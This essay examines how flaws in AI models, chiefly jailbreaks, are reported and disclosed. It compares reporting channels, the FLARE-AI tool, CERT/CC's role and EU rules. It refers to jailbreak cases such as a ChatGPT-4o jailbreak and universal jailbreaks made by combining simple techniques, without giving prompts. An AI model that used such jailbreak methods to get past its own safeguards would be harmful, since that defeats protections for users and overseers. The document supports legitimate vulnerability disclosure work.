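In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can choose to adopt. Those that do promise to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised, to take no legal action over it and to waive conflicting terms of service. Researchers testing these customers' systems no longer have to guess whether a promise written for websites also covers a chatbot.

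These safe-harbour promises cover only testing, one of the three things an owner might refuse, and leave publication to the developer's disclosure policy. A finder could have full permission to look for jailbreaks, keep an account throughout and still have no right to publish if the developer never replies. A safe harbour would not have changed the effect of OpenAI's silence towards BleepingComputer in December 2024, and Kuszmar would still have had to go through CERT/CC or be willing to publish alone.

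## Surveys of AI reporting channels, and who pays for and controls them

David Kuszmar tried to report his ChatGPT-4o jailbreak to OpenAI, the FBI, CISA and a news site before CERT/CC took it up. Someone in his position could now choose from at least a dozen reporting systems, but few of them would help if the developer didn't answer. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 of these systems in *FLARE-AI* (2026), consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and built a website that prepares one report for many recipients.

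### Twelve reporting systems

Four of the systems belong to AI developers. CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE run one each. MITRE is a US non-profit that does research for the government and keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. AVID, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC are public records of AI failures. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, a bug bounty platform for flaws in AI models. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has written a common framework for reporting AI incidents.

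In the table, "route to publication" means that the system has some way of making a reported flaw public.

| System | Accepts reports on | Fields in the form | Anonymous reports | Shares reports with others | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own systems | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | Its own systems | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
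| OpenAI's content form | Its own systems | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own systems | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Any system | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | Any system | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | Any system | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIID | Any system | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
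| AIAAIC | Any system | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | Any system | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Three systems allow anonymous reports, eight share reports with other organisations and nine have a route to publication. Someone who finds a flaw and gets no reply from the developer needs a system that accepts reports on any company's model, passes them on and can publish them. Only CERT/CC, 0DIN and the OECD framework do all three, and a finder can't yet use the OECD framework because it has no public form. Some countries, such as the Netherlands, do use it to share information internally.

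According to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*, someone who reports a flaw without an account can't see the case or take part in it. A finder who wants to stay unknown to the vendor is better off opening an account under an invented name, because the vendor sees only the display name.

A form's length affects who fills it in and how useful it is to the recipient. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that a model's name alone is not enough information. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other firms' products. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box. An intermediary also needs these details to retest a flaw after an update.

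Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or soon will. Recipients called this critical for deciding what to handle first, understandably, since the publication date is also their deadline. Recipients using the other ten systems may not learn the date until the flaw is published.

### What a comparison of forms leaves out

The comparison lists nine systems as having a "route to publication", but doesn't separate those that need the owner's agreement from those that don't. It includes OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd, which forbids disclosure by default, and Anthropic's on HackerOne, where the owner can refuse. CERT/CC gets the same entry, although it publishes without anyone's consent.

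CISA's entry is also misleading for someone who has found a flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues chose the form organisations use to report attacks they have suffered, and note that CISA has others. CISA also coordinates the disclosure of software flaws and publishes advisories through a different system.

The larger limit is that a form shows what an organisation asks for, but not what it does with a report. Nobody submitted test reports for the 12 systems and counted the replies. OpenAI had working forms in December 2024, but that month it did not answer BleepingComputer's message about the ChatGPT-4o jailbreak.

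In 2026, CISA had trouble receiving a report about its own systems. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) recounts how Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security firm GitGuardian, found access keys to CISA's systems in a public code repository. Nine notification emails got no answer. A report through CISA's disclosure platform didn't work either, because the platform was meant for flaws affecting the wider community. CISA learned of the problem on 15 May, when a journalist asked about it. It later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined".

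Six days after publishing its account, CISA joined agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in issuing *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). According to Help Net Security, the guide tells vendors to acknowledge a report within two or three business days and to keep flaw reports separate from customer support. It also advises against blanket confidentiality agreements and silent fixes. AI developers that followed this advice would remove several of the obstacles Kuszmar and Guan met, but the guide is not binding.

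The 49 experts give a better idea of why flaws go unreported. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew they could report flaws to CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues give no tallies, though, so "many" could mean five people or fifteen. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers and 14 for universities, and about a third of the organisations also employ one of the paper's authors. The consultation worked well as a way to improve a design, but it wasn't an opinion poll.

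### How FLARE-AI prepares a report

Suppose the finder who got the teapot shop's chatbot to reveal an address visits the FLARE-AI website. So far, the finder has tested the flaw only on a friend's order, with the friend's permission.

The site first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site stops the report and sends the finder to the proper authorities, because possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the site uses the first two answers to sort the report into one of four types. Here no harm has occurred but an attacker could use the flaw, so the site would presumably prepare a vulnerability report. If a stranger had already used the flaw to steal addresses, it would be a security incident.

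The finder then names the affected system and may leave contact details. In later steps, the finder describes who could be harmed, what happens and how to reproduce it, and the site shows only the questions that fit the earlier answers. It also displays the chosen product's policies so the finder can identify which one the behaviour seems to break. Six questions are compulsory, and the longest version has 30. The optional questions include some about statistical measurements, which matter for a flaw that works only one time in ten, and about whether and when the finder plans to publish.

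At the end, the site turns the answers into a structured file that other organisations' software can read, and it can convert the file to the layout CERT/CC uses. It also suggests recipients based on the answers. The finder can change the list and have the site send the report, or download the file and send it themselves.

The recipients are AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. They don't include the teapot shop or the web agency that gave the chatbot access to every customer's records. The finder would still have to write to the shop and the agency, which could fix this flaw most easily.

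FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of reports. This is a sensible default because a store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, but it means the site can't remind a developer who hasn't replied, and finders who later need to prove when they gave notice have to rely on their own records. Some of the planned features are hard to reconcile with this default. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues describe ways for recipients to search for reports, download them in bulk and update their status, which would require somebody to store the reports.

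### FLARE-AI sends reports but doesn't publish them

FLARE-AI has no publication process of its own. A finder can write in the report that the details will come out within 30 days, but FLARE-AI doesn't verify the flaw, start a countdown or decide anything when the date arrives. Open Bug Bounty does little for a finder after sending a notice, but it tests the page and puts the affected website's name on a public list.

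Press coverage has sometimes overstated what FLARE-AI does. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, compared it to Downdetector, a site that compiles users' reports of outages so that anyone can see whether a service is failing. FLARE-AI doesn't let customers look up which chatbots have open flaws.

Whether a flaw is published depends on which recipients the finder picks. AVID might add it to its public database, and CERT/CC might write a vulnerability note. A finder could send a report to a developer and a public database on the same day, which might leave the developer without a grace period. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues plan to give full technical details only to developers and public information to incident databases. That would help unless a short description is enough to reproduce the flaw, as it might be for a jailbreak based on one simple idea.

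### The link to CERT/CC

CERT/CC is the most important recipient for reports from finders who can't get a response from the developer. Since 2020 it has handled cases through VINCE, an online platform where finders, vendors and CERT/CC's staff exchange messages about a flaw. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reports that Greg Strom, an engineer at the institute that houses CERT/CC, connected FLARE-AI to it.

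CERT/CC's analysts and the institute's AI response team review reports that arrive in VINCE and, if they think it worthwhile, contact the affected developers. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI response team and advised FLARE-AI, says they can then assign CVE identifiers and publish vulnerability notes. A FLARE-AI report can therefore lead to publication without the developer's consent, but only if CERT/CC takes the case. FLARE-AI's link to VINCE makes it easier to ask CERT/CC to do this, though CERT/CC apparently hasn't published a note about a jailbreak of a named developer's model since April 2025.

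Few other recipients were connected at the launch on 1 July 2026. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called the site a demo and wrote that it delivered reports to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, the site produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues had described dozens of possible recipients in their paper, and someone who read only that paper could easily assume that all of them were connected.

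On 17 September 2026 CISA opened its own replacement for VINCE, called VINCE-NT. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ownership and management of the platform passed to CISA's disclosure team. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, finders can still reach CERT/CC through the old VINCE, but from 17 November anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must use the new system.

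It's unclear whether reports from FLARE-AI will reach VINCE-NT. If the link doesn't change, they will go to CERT/CC, which has published jailbreaks before, and CISA will see them only if CERT/CC passes them on or the finder files again. Having to file again would work against the project's purpose, which is to spare finders from filing twice.

VINCE-NT's changes to vendor statuses might be useful for AI cases. French (2026) writes in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that the statuses will follow established formats more closely and be more specific than those in CERT/CC's notes. CERT/CC's "Unknown" status covers both developers who never replied and those who quietly fixed the flaw. More specific statuses would help readers only if developers, or CISA on their behalf, filled them in.

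Neither the launch post nor Carnegie Mellon's announcement gives the number of reports FLARE-AI has sent, how many were acknowledged or how many led to a repair, and no later count seems to be public. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues list its effects on reporting rates and coordination as questions for future research. Their evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found. The sessions improved the form's wording and options, but they can't show whether developers will answer the reports they receive.

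### What became of the 2025 proposals

FLARE-AI carries out part of a plan that Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed the year before in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The 34 authors argued that general-purpose AI lagged far behind software security in handling outside reports, and they asked for changes from people who find flaws, from developers and from whoever would coordinate the two.

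They wanted finders to use standard reports and agreed rules of engagement. FLARE-AI now provides a standard report, but developers keep their own forms, and a developer that accepts FLARE-AI's file may well ask the finder for more information.

They wanted developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal safe harbours. Progress has been patchy. HackerOne's standard safe harbour protects finders only where a customer has adopted it. Google's reward programme recognises four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three, sending reports of forbidden content to other channels. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argued in 2026 that outside researchers still need effective ways to report jailbreaks.

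The third proposal was for shared infrastructure to distribute reports of transferable flaws. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls it a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send standard reports to everyone affected. Stanford HAI reported that the team was in talks with partners about piloting one. The bounty platform Bugcrowd called the idea "brilliant" and expected such a body to manage disclosure timelines as well. (Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, is one of the 34 authors, so this is less independent than it looks.)

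The centre has not been set up as a separate body. FLARE-AI sends the reports, and CERT/CC can manage the timeline if it accepts a case, but no one has agreed to coordinate disclosure of every transferable flaw. When CERT/CC coordinated a disclosure in April 2025, X got 17 days' notice and Microsoft may have got none. A centre that had the full list of developers from the start could notify them all on the same day and set a single disclosure date. This would be a modest improvement and would cost very little.

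Knight reports that Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill in the US Congress in June 2026, after consulting members of the FLARE-AI group. It would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and to maintain a central database of them. Avijit Ghosh, who co-led FLARE-AI, and his colleagues say this would let users compare the safety of different systems. The database would also need rules on how long a flaw stays secret and whether its developer can object, which FLARE-AI has so far avoided making.

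### Who pays, who decides and who can stop publication

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues didn't compare how the 12 systems are funded. The table compares the main channels on the questions used earlier to judge whether an intermediary is disinterested.

| Channel | Who pays | Who decides on publication | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | The US government; CISA is the named sponsor | CERT/CC, for its own notes | CERT/CC; its sponsor indirectly, by ending the money |
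| AVID | Unclear; a non-profit alliance runs it | AVID | AVID |
| AIID | Unclear; a non-profit runs it | AIID's editors, mostly after press coverage | Nobody, once the press has reported the incident |
| 0DIN | Mozilla | 0DIN, presumably under its own policy | Presumably 0DIN |
| HackerOne and Bugcrowd | The owners of the tested systems | The owner, in most cases | The owner |
| FLARE-AI | Unclear; universities and companies supply the staff | The finder and each recipient separately | No single party |

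The bounty platforms are the easiest to judge because their customers are the companies whose flaws would become public. CERT/CC is the only channel in the table that both contacts developers and has published jailbreaks when the developers did not respond.

AIID has little reason to favour a developer. Its founder, Sean McGregor, was a director at a safety research institute in 2024, according to UL Research Institutes' *Importance of Reporting Harmful AI Events Gets Attention from Web Hosting Industry* (2024), and is now a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026). AIID mainly collects harms and near misses that the press has already covered. This makes it useful for learning about past incidents, but poorly suited to reporting a flaw that only the finder knows about. AVID accepts such flaws, but the finder would have to notify the developer separately.

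0DIN is the closest alternative to CERT/CC. It accepts reports on any company's model and deals with the developer on the finder's behalf, much as the Zero Day Initiative does for software. Its owner, Mozilla, isn't a leading developer of AI models, but it has long earned most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. A finder with a Gemini flaw might therefore prefer an intermediary without ties to Google, though those ties don't show that 0DIN would treat Gemini leniently.

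The consultation on FLARE-AI's design included staff from Hugging Face, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA, and the paper's authors include an employee of Google and one of Hugging Face. The developers mostly asked for things that help them sort reports, such as the finder's country, links to the conversation and whether the flaw appeared in an app or through the programming interface. None of the design changes that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues list would delay publication or give a developer a veto, but FLARE-AI doesn't publish anything, so developers had little to delay or veto. A tool that set a 90-day countdown to publication might have attracted fewer developers.

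Hugging Face hosts a large share of the AI models that people can download. Ghosh, one of FLARE-AI's four lead authors, works there, and its *FLARE-AI* page hosted an early version of the reporting form. In September 2026 The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to keep it open. Nvidia publishes its own models and argues that models should almost never receive CVE identifiers.

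The purchase gives Nvidia, which has a stake in the outcome, some influence over Hugging Face, one of FLARE-AI's main contributors. That influence is limited because FLARE-AI holds no archive of reports that a new owner could suppress, its code is open source, and people at MIT, Northeastern and Harvard share the lead. Hugging Face also had a stake before the purchase, because reports may concern models on its own site. The practical risk is that Nvidia loses interest and lets the staff time lapse, which can easily end a free public service.

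### Dependence on one government agency

CERT/CC is independent of AI developers but depends on the US government, and its reporting form is labelled "Sponsored by CISA". Since September, CISA has handled its own cases on its own platform, so it no longer has the same practical reason to keep CERT/CC's platform going. It could decide that it no longer needs to pay an outside body for similar work, though the announcements include no such plan.

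The CVE programme, which MITRE runs with federal money, came within a day of running out of funding in April 2025. Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding* reports that the government then extended the contract by 11 months. CISA later said it would keep paying beyond that, but according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*, even the programme's board couldn't see what the new contract contained.

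A lapse in the CVE programme would hurt some AI reports more than others. Neither of CERT/CC's jailbreak notes has a CVE identifier, so both would have been the same without the programme. Reports of flaws in the software around a model, however, need identifiers to reach the security tools that most firms use.

CISA also wants AI companies to have a bigger role in the CVE programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes Lindsey Cerkovnik, the head of CISA's vulnerability response branch, as saying in April that they "should be better represented". There is a fair argument for this, since companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now find large numbers of flaws in other people's software. But others also find flaws in these companies' products, and an AI developer that became a numbering authority for its own models would get the first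 chance to decide whether a reported flaw was a vulnerability.

Cerkovnik won't be at CISA to finish this work. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that she was leaving for a new job. One departure proves little about an agency, but a finder who relies on CERT/CC also depends on a few people at CISA continuing to think its work is worth paying for.

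Other countries' teams could reduce that dependence, and in the European Union the law already requires them to exist.

### European rules and hosted models

Article 12 of NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, requires each member state to designate one of its national response teams as a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator acts as a trusted intermediary between the finder of a flaw and the owner of the product or service if either asks. Its tasks include identifying and contacting the owner, helping the finder, negotiating the publication date and handling flaws that affect several owners. Finders can ask to remain anonymous.

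The article covers services as well as products, so it probably covers a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, but it's less certain that it covers every flaw in the chatbot. NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. The teapot shop's leak of addresses clearly fits. Someone who finds a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions could argue that it fits too, because EU law counts harm to people other than a system's users as part of a cyber threat. The developer could reply that getting a bad answer from a model isn't an attack on its security. No court seems to have settled the point.

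Even where Article 12 applies, it requires the coordinator to negotiate but doesn't expressly allow it to publish against the owner's wishes. Each country's law and the team's own policy decide what happens if the owner never replies, so a finder might get a firm deadline in one member state and only written requests in another. Designating a team also doesn't guarantee that it will act on reports, since many of the national teams that answered in the 2016 website experiment never opened a report.

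The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation on products that contain software. Since 11 September 2026, it has required a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours to the national coordinator and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification must follow within 72 hours. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If it fails to do so in time, the coordinator may inform them when that is proportionate and necessary to limit the damage.

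That last power is a legal form of disclosure without the owner's consent, and it is stronger than anything in Article 12. It applies only to severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already using, so it doesn't help someone who finds a flaw that nobody has exploited. The duty to have a coordinated disclosure policy would help them, but it starts in December 2027.

The Act covers hosted models only in part. A service that people use purely through a web browser isn't a product under the Act. But if a developer also distributes an app that can't work without the model on the developer's servers, the processing on those servers counts as part of the product. The Act could therefore cover ChatGPT's phone app but not the same model in a browser. This follows from the Act's definitions, but regulators may draw the line elsewhere. A downloadable model is closer to ordinary software,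 although the Act treats free and open-source software more leniently.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. It covers harm that has occurred and reports from the provider, so it gives outside finders no channel. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for the EU's AI Office or national regulators either, though Longpre, Zhu and colleagues say some recipients of its reports can forward them.

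### Too many reports

All of these channels need people to read the reports. In 2026 Apple limited the number of reports a researcher could send to its reward programme and imposed a 30-day wait on those who reached the limit, because AI-generated reports of imaginary flaws had flooded it. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, describes how Bynario, an Italian startup, used ChatGPT to find a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but couldn't report it because it had reached the limit. Bynario's chief executive estimated the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000. The estimate comes from the firm that found the flaw, but a flaw this serious is certainly worth reviewing.

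Apple lets researchers ask for a higher limit, and it has since contacted Bynario. The cap wasn't unreasonable, since reading false reports takes time away from true ones. But it restricts good and bad reporters alike until someone sorts them, which Apple lacked the staff to do. Bynario could also have gone to an intermediary such as the Zero Day Initiative or CERT/CC, which would have had its own way of reaching Apple.

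The official CVE catalogue is growing quickly too. Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, counted an average of 174 new records a day in the first months of 2026, up from 132 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He expected about 70,000 for the year. The records have passed some check, so the number of reports submitted must be larger.

Jailbreaks could make duplicate reports a worse problem, because they are easy to vary. A co-author of the AI Frontiers article found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that anyone could look up. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that reports with slightly different prompts could overwhelm the system, and suggested software that recognises reports with the same meaning. FLARE-AI keeps no reports, so it can't compare new ones with old ones, and each recipient would have to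 find the duplicates itself.

Sending one report to many recipients also multiplies the work. Suppose finders report 100 jailbreaks a week, each of which reportedly works one time in ten on a dozen developers' models, and only 20 of the reports are sound. If every developer tries each jailbreak 29 times, the developers make 34,800 tries a week. If a coordinator first tests each jailbreak on one model, it makes 2,900 tries and discards most of the unsound reports. Testing the 20 sound ones on the other 11 models takes another 6,380 tries, for a total of 9,280.

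These numbers are invented, and the saving shrinks if most reports are sound, but they suggest that FLARE-AI works better as a way into CERT/CC or a similar body than as a mailing list for developers. The coordinator has to make all 2,900 of the first tries, using accounts that developers might suspend and money from a sponsor that may have other priorities. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told Knight that the main challenges for schemes like FLARE-AI are a flood of minor reports and a lack of credible backing. The two are connected, because a channel without secure funding has no staff to review the reports.

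The US government plans a clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, to coordinate the handling of flaws that AI tools find. Carnegie Mellon expects FLARE-AI and CERT/CC to feed into it. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts consider the government's promises about it overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to repair first. A body that ranks flaws would help a finder with an unanswered jailbreak report only if it also wrote to the developer and set a date.
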